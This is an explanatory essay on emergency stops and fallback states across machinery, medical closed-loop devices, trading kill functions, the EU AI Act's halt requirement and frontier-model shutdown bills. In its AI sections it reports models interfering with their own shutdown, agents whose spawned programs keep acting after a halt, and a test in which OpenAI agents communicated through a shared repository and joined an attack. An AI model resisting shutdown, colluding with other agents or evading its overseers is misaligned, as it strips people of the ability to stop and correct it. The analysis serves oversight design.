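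Suppose a factory wants to put a light curtain in front of a press. The curtain detects any object at least 30 millimetres wide. It takes 0.02 seconds to react, the control system takes 0.03 seconds, and the press takes 0.35 seconds to come to rest, so *T* is 0.4 seconds. For a curtain this fine, *D* is eight times the amount by which the detectable width exceeds 14 millimetres, which gives 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. The example assumes no extra allowance is needed.

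The designer first uses the standard's hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second. Over 0.4 seconds, the hand travels 800 millimetres, and adding 128 millimetres gives a distance of 928 millimetres. Because this exceeds 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, as long as the final distance is at least 500 millimetres. The result is 640 + 128 = 768 millimetres, which is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger.

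An inspector can check this with a stopping-time meter and a tape measure. If the brakes have worn since installation and the press now takes 0.45 seconds to stop, *T* rises to 0.5 seconds and the required distance to 928 millimetres. A curtain installed at the original required distance is now 160 millimetres too close, and the factory can move it or repair the brakes. Two inspectors who measured the same press would reach the same verdict without having to judge whether it stops "quickly".

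The formula works because *T* includes only equipment response times. It can't give a comparable distance for an emergency stop button, because someone first has to notice the danger, understand it and decide to act, and nobody can put an upper limit on how long that takes.

### The button at Davis station

The escalator death at Davis station in Massachusetts in February 2026 shows how long help can take to arrive. Steven McCluskey, 40, fell near the bottom of a moving escalator shortly before five in the morning, and the machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. About twelve people walked past, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A passer-by called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes, and transit staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him.

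The design was not obviously at fault. Braddish's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority's statement, which describes a red button labelled "STOP" at the top and bottom of each escalator that anyone may press. An inspector could have confirmed this the day before the accident. Perez notes that two riders tried to help by pulling at McCluskey, but they soon moved on, and neither used the button.

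After the death, the authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. The Boston television station WHDH (2026) reported that in July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and the person ahead pressed the emergency stop. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but one incident is weak evidence of that, especially since the person who pressed the button was next to the accident.

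Making a button more prominent also adds risk, because a sudden stop can throw riders off balance. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. London discourages misuse with a fine for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. A drafter can adjust signs and penalties, but neither provides a measurable stopping time when a bystander must decide whether to press the button. The EU rule that an emergency stop may only back up other safeguards is the better response, because it requires the manufacturer to protect people even if nobody presses the button.

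### Why an inspector can audit a machine, and where AI differs

When an inspector presses an emergency stop on a quiet afternoon and times the result, the test supports a conclusion about an accident that has not happened yet. The inference depends on three premises:

1. The hazard is known. The manufacturer could identify in advance what might hurt people, such as a blade, a crushing point or a falling load.
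2. The safe state is known. There is a condition, usually standstill without power, in which the hazard has ended, and an instrument can confirm that the machine has reached it.
3. The machine is passive. Momentum may delay the stop, but nothing in the machine works against it or behaves differently because a test is under way.

If all three hold, the machine should stop in an emergency as it did in the test. Wear and component faults can still prevent this, and repeated tests and performance levels address those risks.

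Adding AI to a machine does not necessarily invalidate any of the premises. A robot arm that uses a neural network to choose its movements can still crush a hand and is still safe at standstill, and an emergency stop circuit that cuts the power does not depend on what the network computes. Problems arise when AI performs the protective function itself. A light curtain reacts to anything wide enough to block a beam, but the forklift's camera system has to recognise a person, and a short stopping time does not protect someone it fails to recognise. An inspector would also need to know what share of people the system detects in realistic conditions. That share depends on lighting, clothing and the choice of test cases.

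A software agent with access to a browser, a company's files and its bank account is a much worse fit, because its provider cannot list every harm it might do the way a press manufacturer lists crushing points. Limiting the agent's permissions would help, much as the Machinery Regulation confines a self-evolving machine to a defined task and movement space. If an agent can pay only approved suppliers, and no more than €500 a day, the provider knows the worst financial loss without having to predict how it might happen.

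AI systems also may not remain passive during a stop, because AI models in experiments have interfered with their own shutdown. Perez's partial remedy is to act on the program that carries out the model's requests. That program is conventional software, so someone can revoke its password or cut its connection whatever the model produces. This resembles an emergency stop circuit that bypasses a robot's control software, and it works only while the agent has no access to the stop mechanism. An attacker gained such access at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where investigators in 2017 found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez reports that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

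The premise that stopping a system puts it in a safe state is the hardest to defend. Even some physical devices have no safe "off", and a medical device that keeps a patient alive may need a fallback mode instead. An inspector could measure how long an AI agent takes to stop issuing new requests, perhaps as precisely as the stopping time of a press, but a payment order the agent sent a second earlier could still be going through the bank.

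## Fallback in medical devices when stopping would do harm

Many patients on a ventilator cannot breathe without it, so a button that stopped the machine would put them in immediate danger. Stopping an insulin pump does harm more slowly. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and if a pump delivers none for several hours, they can develop ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin can also kill, by lowering blood glucose too far. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a new type of automated insulin controller in 2019, it warned in a statement quoted by MobiHealthNews that lost communication between the connected devices could result in too much or too little insulin being delivered.

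The FDA calls such equipment physiologic closed-loop devices. A sensor measures something in the patient's body, an algorithm compares the reading with a target, and a pump or similar part adjusts the treatment. A ventilator belongs to this class if it adjusts oxygen to suit the patient's readings, but not if it only holds oxygen at the level a clinician has set, because it then regulates only itself, as *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* explains. If a physiologic closed-loop ventilator loses the patient's readings, it can no longer adjust the oxygen sensibly, but it still has to keep the patient breathing.

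### Fallback, stop, alarm and handover

IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, defines a fallback mode as the mode or state that a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses the same definition. In this mode, the device stops adjusting treatment automatically, but treatment can continue.

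The definition does not require the new state to be safe. A pump that stopped working after a sensor fault would arguably satisfy it, so a legislature that copied the definition would need a separate clause on what the fallback must achieve.

Suppose a ventilator loses its reading of the patient's blood oxygen. A stop would end the breaths it delivers. An alarm would call a nurse but leave the treatment unchanged. In a handover, the nurse would take over setting the oxygen. In a fallback mode, the ventilator would keep delivering breaths and hold the oxygen at a preset level until the nurse arrives. The stop categories for machinery don't describe this fallback, because they all end with the machine at a standstill.

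For some medical devices, an immediate stop is still the right response. IEC 60601-2-1, the standard for the electron accelerators used in radiotherapy, requires two dose-monitoring systems, each able to end the irradiation. Staff can deliver a missing dose later but cannot remove an excess one. The nerve stimulator in *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* also has a circuit that cuts the stimulation power at once if the voltage or current exceeds its limit, without involving the device's processor.

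A short stop can be part of the treatment. FDA's *Product Classification* database has a category for controllers that suspend insulin at set glucose thresholds and later resume it. Stopping the pump for half an hour may protect someone whose glucose is falling, but stopping it overnight could put the same person in hospital. A rule that named "pump off" as the safe state would need to specify which patients it applies to and how long the pump may stay off.

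### What the standard requires

IEC 60601-1-10 was first published in 2007, and IEC (2020) is the current consolidated version. It applies to both simple controllers and neural networks. According to its introduction, classical software validation can be insufficient to ensure acceptable risk under all clinical conditions.

The standard includes fallback in the equipment specification, which the manufacturer writes. The manufacturer must also describe the attributes of the target, the controller's output, the measurement and any other patient data the controller uses. For an insulin controller, these would include the target glucose, the dose it orders and the glucose reading. The manufacturer must then verify the controller and validate the whole system. It must also analyse disturbances, such as a second drug that changes the patient's response.

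The device must let users see the current values of the same quantities and provide a way to log them. The manufacturer sets the detail and duration of the log according to the hazards it has identified. The technical description must contain a block diagram and a theory of operation, and an assessor checks compliance by inspecting the document. This is mostly a process rule, and the manufacturer chooses the numbers.

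### What the FDA recommends and what it requires

The FDA's 2023 guidance is not binding, but it is more explicit about the person who has to take over. It recommends that manufacturers describe every fallback mode and the conditions for entering and leaving each automated mode, and that they consider limits on the treatment. For example, a device that delivers oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21 percent, roughly its share of ordinary air.

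If a fallback mode relies on the user to respond, the manufacturer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and the device should not obstruct a manual takeover. FDA recommends testing sensor dropouts, pump failures and worst-case patients, and verifying that users can do the tasks the fallback assigns them. If the instructions tell users to recognise a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should supply test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. Green wanted similar evidence from government agencies that rely on human oversight, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require it.

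The labelling should explain what can trigger each fallback mode and how users should respond. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency in practice sessions. The guidance has little on machine learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and its data, and to discuss their test plans with the agency.

The binding rules for insulin controllers are the special controls in section 862.1356 of the federal device regulations. They grew out of a 2019 application by the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, and FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added them to those regulations. A controller that fails to meet them automatically falls into the highest risk class, where the manufacturer needs full premarket approval before anyone can sell the device.

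The manufacturer must document measures that maintain safe therapy when communication with a sensor or pump drops and when it returns. Validation tests must show that, during the interruption, the device handles and logs critical events such as a blocked tube or an unconfirmed command. The controller must also keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds. A human factors study must show that intended users can operate the device safely.

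The manufacturer also needs a training plan for users and healthcare providers. The labelling must list the compatible drugs and devices, state the wireless quality the system needs, and describe the device's safety, such as the rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis in the clinical study.

These controls do not set a default dose or a time limit. They use the phrase "as determined by FDA" ten times, which leaves much of the standard to the judgment of the agency's reviewers. That can work because the FDA reviews each new controller before sale and can ask for another test. The same wording would be much weaker in a law under which providers assess their own systems.

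### When an insulin controller loses its glucose sensor

Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin. Its algorithm doses insulin from recent sensor readings in automated mode and is off in manual mode, according to an FDA clearance letter (2025). The algorithm runs on the pump, so it can calculate doses without a phone.

After 20 minutes without sensor data, the controller enters a fallback mode called "Automated: Limited", according to a clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces. The user then receives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, the background amount that the body needs between meals. Full automatic dosing resumes when a valid glucose reading arrives.

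The 20 minutes matter because the controller may be working from an old reading in the meantime. Consider a hypothetical controller that keeps its last dosing rate, *r*, until the time limit, *t*, and then drops to the basal rate, *b*:

*extra insulin = (r − b) × t*

If the last rate was 3 units an hour and the basal rate is 0.9, the extra insulin over 20 minutes is 2.1 × ⅓ = 0.7 units. If each unit lowers a user's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the extra insulin lowers it by another 35. A drop from 180 to 145 mg/dL would be fine, but a drop from 100 to 65 would take her below 70, the usual threshold for low glucose. If the limit were one hour, the extra insulin would be 2.1 units and the calculated drop 105 mg/dL, more than the starting level of 100.

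The wording "no more than" the basal rate sets only a maximum, so a pump that delivered no insulin would satisfy it. This protects the patient from an overdose but not from ketoacidosis. A regulator drafting such a rule would also want a minimum, or a limit on how long delivery may stay below the basal rate.

The alarm may come from a different product than the controller. A Medtronic algorithm described in FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) has no user interface, so its alerts appear on the pump or in an app, which may run on the patient's own phone. A law that required "the controller" to sound an alarm would not cover this arrangement. The FDA's guidance recommends that the user be told why the mode changed, how much drug the device has delivered and how to fix the problem.

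Resuming automatic control can also be dangerous. Our user might have injected three units by hand during the outage, and unless someone enters them, the controller will calculate the next dose without them. The guidance recommends that a device prompt the user about manually delivered treatment before automatic control resumes. Machinery law requires a deliberate human action before a restart. Omnipod 5 instead resumes automatically on a valid reading, which is defensible because a sleeping user is probably better off with a working controller than with a fixed rate.

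A reviewer can check much of this sequence from test records:

| Step | What test records can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The controller registered the loss when a tester disconnected the sensor | Whether it would detect a reading that is plausible but wrong |
| Time allowed | The mode changed 20 minutes after the last reading | Whether 20 minutes is short enough for every user |
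| Default rate | The pump delivered no more than the basal rate | Whether that rate suits this user today |
| Alarm | The alert went out and someone acknowledged it | Whether that person understood it |
| Resumption | Automatic dosing returned only after a valid reading | Whether the user had injected insulin in the meantime |

The special controls also make such checks possible after a real incident, because they require the controller to store its commands and their confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and acknowledgements, and every loss of connection. The records must be kept only for "an adequate period", which is vaguer than the one-year and five-year periods in the Machinery Regulation.

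The default rate is the hardest item to judge. A basal rate that is right for a quiet afternoon may be too high during a run, when the body responds more strongly to insulin. Omnipod 5 has an activity setting that reduces delivery and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL, but the user has to select it.

### Failures in use

A 2024 recall involved the pump that Tandem sells with the controller from its 2019 application. One version of its iPhone app kept crashing and restarting, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. Pumps shut down earlier than users expected and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's recall notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths as of mid-April 2024. Falling back to the basal rate would not have helped, because the pump needs power to deliver it. The fault also began in an accessory, so a test that only disconnected the sensor would not have triggered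 it.

Wrong readings can be worse than missing ones. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave falsely low values, which could lead people to eat sugar they did not need or to skip insulin. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide potentially linked to the problem. Many users read these sensors themselves, so this was mainly a failure of measurement. But an automated pump receiving the same values would have cut insulin for someone who needed more, and its fallback for missing data would not have been triggered.

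Neither figure is a failure rate, because injuries are counted only if somebody reports them, and nobody counts the nights when a fallback worked and the user slept through it.

Similar measurement errors affect other devices. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can misread patients with darker skin, so staff miss low oxygen and leave it untreated. A ventilator that relied on such a reading could give too little oxygen without detecting a fault. Redundant sensors would catch some of these errors, though two sensors of the same design may make the same error.

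Handover also has a weakness, because users get little practice in working without a device that usually works. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* reports concerns that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security. The FDA lists loss of skill among the hazards manufacturers should consider. It also warns that the resulting errors can't always be predicted before people use a device in realistic conditions, and recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when a fallback mode begins. I would give these records more weight than a bench test of the alarm.

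### How EU device law and the AI Act fit together

In the EU, a medical device that contains AI can fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the group that coordinates national device authorities, explains how the two laws combine. Whether the AI Act treats a device as high-risk depends largely on the device's risk class under the Medical Device Regulation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III count as high-risk, while devices that a hospital makes for its own use generally do not.

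The consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that the AI Act does not change the device's medical risk class. Manufacturers can build the Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical documentation and conformity assessment, provided they cover the requirements of both the Act and medical device law. So a sensor-loss test could serve as evidence under both laws.

The Medical Device Regulation requires that devices with software have appropriate means to reduce the risks or loss of performance caused by a single fault. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns a person's ability to oversee the system and interrupt it. A ventilator with a button that stopped all ventilation would serve the AI Act's aim at the expense of the Regulation's. The sensible reading is that the clinician must be able to switch off the AI's adjustments while the ventilator keeps working. Manufacturers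 would benefit from a standard that made this explicit.

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the part of the Act where Article 14 applies directly. It kept medical devices there, although the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them too. Article 14 will still not cover some automated devices. An insulin controller that applies a fixed formula may not "infer" anything in the Act's sense. Only device law would then apply, even though a sensor failure would endanger the user just as much as with a controller the Act covers.

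### Fallback for systems with many purposes

This kind of fallback may work only because an insulin pump does one thing. Its designer can specify a default rate in advance and test it, whereas a general-purpose AI agent has no equivalent default.

This objection has considerable merit, because even two automated functions can complicate a fallback. The FDA's guidance gives the example of a device that controls both blood pressure and the depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so a fixed dose of blood-pressure drug may stop being suitable if the other function keeps changing the anaesthetic. If each function can be either automatic or in fallback, two functions have four combinations, which a manufacturer can test thoroughly, but ten functions have 1,024.

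But a default can do harm even when the system's purpose is narrow, as the runner with too much basal insulin shows, so someone has to be able to take over before it does. An insulin user can check her glucose with a finger prick and inject by hand. A hospital that had replaced its night staff with an automated system would have nobody to take over, even if the system's purpose were narrow.

A device can have a fallback however complex its algorithm is. The basal rate is a number stored in advance, so a pump can deliver it whether a short formula or a large neural network normally sets the dose. This default must keep working when the algorithm fails.

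An agent with many tasks would need a fallback only for those whose interruption could hurt someone. If a hospital's agent writes appointment letters and adjusts infusions, the letters can wait, but the infusions need a tested default rate and a nurse within reach. A rule could bar the agent from any task that could cause harm if interrupted until the fallback for that task has passed a test, and an inspector could compare the agent's permissions with the list of tested fallbacks. Whoever connects the model to the infusion pump would have to be responsible for that list, because the model's provider may not know about the connection.

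## Halting software in a safe state

The designers of an insulin pump can name the state it should fall back to and test it. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires something comparable of every high-risk AI system, whatever the system does. In the text on the European Commission's website, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez notes that no other provision of the Act requires providers to build systems that can halt. The Act defines neither "halt" nor "safe state".

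### What point (e) asks for

Much of the wording leaves room for argument. Overseers must be able to intervene "or" interrupt, so a provider could claim that a control for pausing one function is enough. A "similar procedure" could be a single command or a page of instructions, whereas an emergency stop on a machine must respond to a single human action. The wording sets no time limit, and it requires only that the procedure allow the system to reach a safe state.

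"Halt" can mean at least three things: the model produces no more output, the program around it takes no more actions, or the actions the program has already started also end. A factory press stops completely within a fraction of a second, but in software hours can pass between the first of these events and the last.

Given the purpose of oversight under Article 14, a safe state is presumably one in which the system no longer adds to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so a halt that leaves job applicants on unequal terms may fall short even though nobody is in physical danger. Recital 75 in the Act's preamble mentions "fail-safe plans", mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when an anomaly occurs or when it operates outside set boundaries. It does not describe the state in which the system should end up.

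Perez points out that the provider's technical documentation must assess its oversight measures, and that missing documentation can lead to a restriction or a recall. An inspector can therefore demand the provider's account of how the system halts, although the Act does not specify what a good account would contain.

### A recruitment system stopped halfway

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications and plans to interview 20 people. Its software reads the CVs in order of arrival, scores each one with a language model from another company, and ranks the applicants. After 300 CVs, a recruiter notices that people with foreign degrees are all near the bottom. She presses stop, and no more scores appear.

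The software has stopped running, but the ranking now contains only half the applicants. If the employer invites the top 20 from it, the average chance of an interview doubles from 3.3 to 6.7 percent for the first half and falls to zero for everyone who applied later. The people with foreign degrees still have their low scores. If the software also sends rejections automatically, some of them may already have been rejected and accepted other jobs.

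*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, written by Italian academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, contains 488 questions for providers of such tools. Three concern point (e): how the interruption procedure works, how overseers can detect a malfunction and record their response, and, after a halt, "how are previously processed instances handled?"

That last question is the right one, but the provider has to answer it. One provider might let recruiters keep the 300 scores and assess everyone else by hand, while another might delete every score and start again. Both would have a documented procedure, but the applicants would fare very differently.

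Keeping the scores makes little sense if the recruiter stopped the software because she distrusted them. Deleting them treats applicants more equally but destroys evidence that someone might need to prove discrimination. In a better end state, the software would hide the scores from recruiters, preserve them in a log, and hold back all shortlists and rejections until a named person decides how to assess all 600 applicants. It would also have to discard late results, because the outside model may still be processing requests it received before the stop.

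An inspector could test this by submitting 600 invented applications, pressing stop midway, and then checking the shortlist, the outgoing mail and the log. The recruitment questions also suggest measuring the time between the first logged warning of a risk and the logged suspension. If the warning came at 10:04 and the suspension at 10:31, the employer took 27 minutes. This figure is easy to verify, but it measures only how fast the employer reacted.

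### A payment agent with orders pending

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Of this month's 100 invoices, it has paid 40 and scheduled 25 for the bank to pay at 5:00 p.m. It has also just started a second program that will look for unscheduled invoices every 15 minutes, beginning at 3:15 p.m., and submit them for immediate payment. At 3:00 p.m., an accountant stops the agent after discovering that a fraudster has changed some of the suppliers' account numbers.

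The agent does nothing more after three o'clock, but the second program pays the remaining 35 invoices at 3:15, and the bank makes the 25 scheduled payments at five. On a narrow reading of "halt", the system stops at three, even though 60 payments go out afterwards.

The accountant needed to do three separate jobs:

| Job | What it involves here | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| End new actions | Revoke both programs' access to the bank account | The company's own staff |
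| Cancel pending actions | Withdraw the 25 scheduled payments before five o'clock | The bank |
| Repair completed actions | Recover money from the 40 payments already made | The bank, the recipients and perhaps a court |

The company can stop the agent from taking new actions without outside help, so a law could set a short deadline for that. It can cancel payments only within the time the bank allows. Recovering the money may take months or fail, so a rule that treated the agent as stopped only once the money was back would make compliance depend on the fraudster.

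Cancelling all 25 scheduled payments could also do harm. If they included wages, it would hurt employees who had nothing to do with the fraud. A person could instead put all 25 on hold and release the correct ones before five. Repairs also require new actions, so the company should not leave them to the agent that made the mistakes.

Point (e) probably does not cover this agent, because paying suppliers is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. It could well apply if a public agency used a similar agent to decide who qualifies for a benefit and then pay them.

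### Six places to halt an agent

Perez's six sites for halting an agent show why the accountant's stop achieved so little. Different parties usually control them, and each halt leaves something running:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The deployer | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
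| The server that runs the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | The model, for its other users, and the program itself if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model's provider | The program, with its requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Work on processors that firms already own, because export controls cover buying chips and not running them |
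| The power supply | The utility or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

Halting an AI agent on one machine does not stop work it has passed to others, because each machine soon has what it needs to continue alone. Once a bank holds a scheduled payment, for example, it can make the payment without the agent. If the agent has handed work to a second program, that program may be a simple script that never calls the model, and would then go on paying invoices after the model's provider had shut the model down.

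The accountant's best first step is to act at the interfaces by revoking the access that both programs use. Neither can then submit another payment, though the 25 scheduled ones remain with the bank. Cutting the power would be the worst first step. Perez warns that it can corrupt the logs, and the company needs those to find out which payments the agent has made. Perez found almost no law on what to preserve during a stop. A partial exception is a set of Chinese rules from 2026 on human-like chatbots, which require a provider that stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

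The list of six is not exhaustive. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated during a test through a shared repository of software components, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez treats the repository as another place where someone could have intervened. Halting a single agent would have left its messages in the repository for the others to act on.

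How much this matters depends largely on what an agent can access. If the payment agent has one account at one bank, revoking one credential ends all new payments, and the other five sites hardly matter. If it can also use a company card and email staff who treat its messages as instructions, the accountant needs a complete list of its credentials and of every program it has started.

The Act can also assign the duty to a firm that controls few of the sites. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider, while the original company may still run the model. The original company must give the new provider technical access and help, but Perez notes that the Act requires this for conformity assessment, not for stopping the system.

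### A kill function that names its end state

An EU rule for stopping trading software does not use the word "safe". It applies to algorithmic trading, in which programs set the price, timing or size of orders with little or no human involvement. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately as an emergency measure. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The rule began to apply on 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

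An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Once a firm has cancelled all its unexecuted orders, none remain on any exchange, and the exchanges' records can confirm this. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could not cancel only a faulty algorithm's orders.

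ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, accepts a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button for all of a firm's systems, as long as a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset (*Kill functionality*, 2017). It also recommends gradual procedures, because withdrawing many orders at once can disturb a market.

The rules for trading separate the three jobs that the accountant faced:

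- To end new actions, a firm's testing methods must ensure that it can switch off an algorithm where necessary in stressed markets. Cancelling orders without doing this would achieve little, since the algorithm could replace them within milliseconds.
- To cancel pending actions, the firm has its kill function. Exchanges must have one too, and they use it when a member is technically unable to delete its own orders, among other cases.
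- Repair falls under a narrower power. The rules for exchanges, which the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, reproduces in its handbook, provide for cancelling or revoking completed transactions when certain of an exchange's own systems malfunction. A trader's mistake is not a malfunction of that kind.

The regulation also requires an annual stress test to check that the firm's controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The AI Act sets no comparable test load for a stop button.

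Even so, Article 12 sets no numerical time limit for "immediately", and the end state may be far from safe for the firm. If an algorithm has bought a billion dollars of shares by mistake, cancelling its remaining orders leaves the firm owning those shares while their price falls. Article 12 is easier to enforce than point (e) because an inspector can look up the fact it specifies, and the people who drafted it are the ones who have to judge whether that fact amounts to safety.

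### Knight Capital and Citigroup

The corresponding American rule focuses on prevention and does not expressly require a kill function. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to markets to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. The broker alone must directly control them, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

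The SEC first enforced it against Knight Capital, a large American broker. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new trading code that a technician had installed on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions activated an old function that kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. The firm was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million and paid a penalty of $12 million.

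Knight's staff had no written procedure for such an emergency. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well. A kill function that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have helped only a little, because so many orders became trades almost at once. Knight needed a way to stop new orders by disconnecting the system from the market.

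Cancellation mattered much more in Citigroup's case ten years later. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up contained 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion, and an algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion in small portions scheduled across the day.

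Further controls suspended most of these orders while they were executing. The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07 and cancelled everything at 9:10:30, "after several attempts". Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, and orders worth another $24.6 billion were still available for execution. A major index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

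The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large British firms, fined it another £33.9 million. They cited weak limits, poor monitoring and a lack of care, but not a breach of Article 12. Three and a half minutes is a long time under a rule that requires immediate cancellation, but the FCA's notice does not explain why the trader needed several attempts.

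PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also criticises Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. This criticism applies equally to AI agents. The company with the payment agent could test the agent's stop button and the bank's cancellation form separately, without ever checking whether the second program keeps paying.

Supervisors have since published little about whether kill functions work. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms, but none of its findings concern kill functions. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Some firms had weak testing or outdated policies, and some had left parts of the regulation out of their annual self-assessments. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading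 controls* (2025).

Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* recounts how a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted a joint EU review of pre-trade controls two years later. The law firm CMS's summary of the findings, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, describes firms' practices as often divergent and not always robust. ESMA (2026) issued guidance in February on the areas where national supervisors had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. A precise rule evidently does not guarantee that supervisors will check compliance in the same way or report what they find.

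### Whether "safe state" is too vague to enforce

The case against point (e) can be set out in five steps:

1. An inspector can enforce a requirement only if she can tell a system that meets it from one that does not.
2. To apply point (e), she has to know which states are safe.
3. The Act does not define a safe state.
4. Each provider therefore chooses its own, and reasonable providers will choose differently.
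5. So the inspector cannot show that any of them is in breach.

The third step is clearly true, and the recruitment example supports the fourth. The first is weaker than it looks, because Citigroup's fines rested partly on a duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence", which is no more precise than "safe state". The conclusion also goes too far, since some systems would fail on any reading of "safe state", such as recruitment software that kept sending rejections after the recruiter pressed stop.

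But the Citigroup fines came two years after the event, from regulators that knew the firm well. The PRA had repeatedly warned it about its trading controls. A vague duty can support a penalty once harm has occurred and investigators have reconstructed what happened. The objection succeeds on the narrower point that such a duty is much less useful to a provider that has to decide before sale what its stop button should do, or to an inspector who wants to test the button before anyone gets hurt.

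The usual reply is that technical standards can define the safe state sector by sector. Trading law developed this way, with a directive setting general duties, ESMA drafting the technical detail, and the Commission turning the draft into a binding regulation. The chemical industry goes further and defines a safe state for each site. Perez describes automatic shutdown systems that bring a plant to that state in a set order when a measurement crosses a threshold, and the operator must show the authorities that its protections are adequate. A standard for recruitment software could likewise require the software to hide the scores and hold the rejections.

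Trading had two advantages, however. Every pending action is an order, and an exchange records each one and can cancel it. Recruitment software comes close to this if all its applications are in one database. An agent that sends emails, edits records and hires contractors does not, and it may work in several sectors on the same day. For such agents, standards for each type of action would probably work better than standards for each sector. The sender can often cancel a scheduled bank transfer but usually cannot recall an email after a few seconds. A standard could therefore require the agent to get a person's approval before any action that nobody can cancel.

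Some of the choices also concern fairness, such as whether 300 applicants should lose their scores so that another 300 can compete on equal terms. Engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to settle such questions. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a provider may depart from one and argue that its own end state is safe. The inspector would then have to judge that claim against the phrase "safe state", which the Act does not define.

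## Shutting down a frontier model under proposed bills

Even if the recruiter's stop button had worked, the language model behind her software would have kept running for other customers. A shutdown stops a model for everyone. Legislators in California, Washington and London have proposed shutdown rules aimed mainly at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026.

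### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) defined shutdown the most carefully of these bills. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly retrained copies and copies combined with other software.

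If a developer is training a new version of its model while the old version answers customers and a copy of it runs inside a coding tool, this definition requires all three to stop. An inspector could list the developer's training runs and running copies and check that each one is off. The bill did not define "controlled", which weakens the definition. If a customer runs a copy on its own servers under a licence that the developer can revoke, the developer has legal power over the copy but may have no technical means of stopping it.

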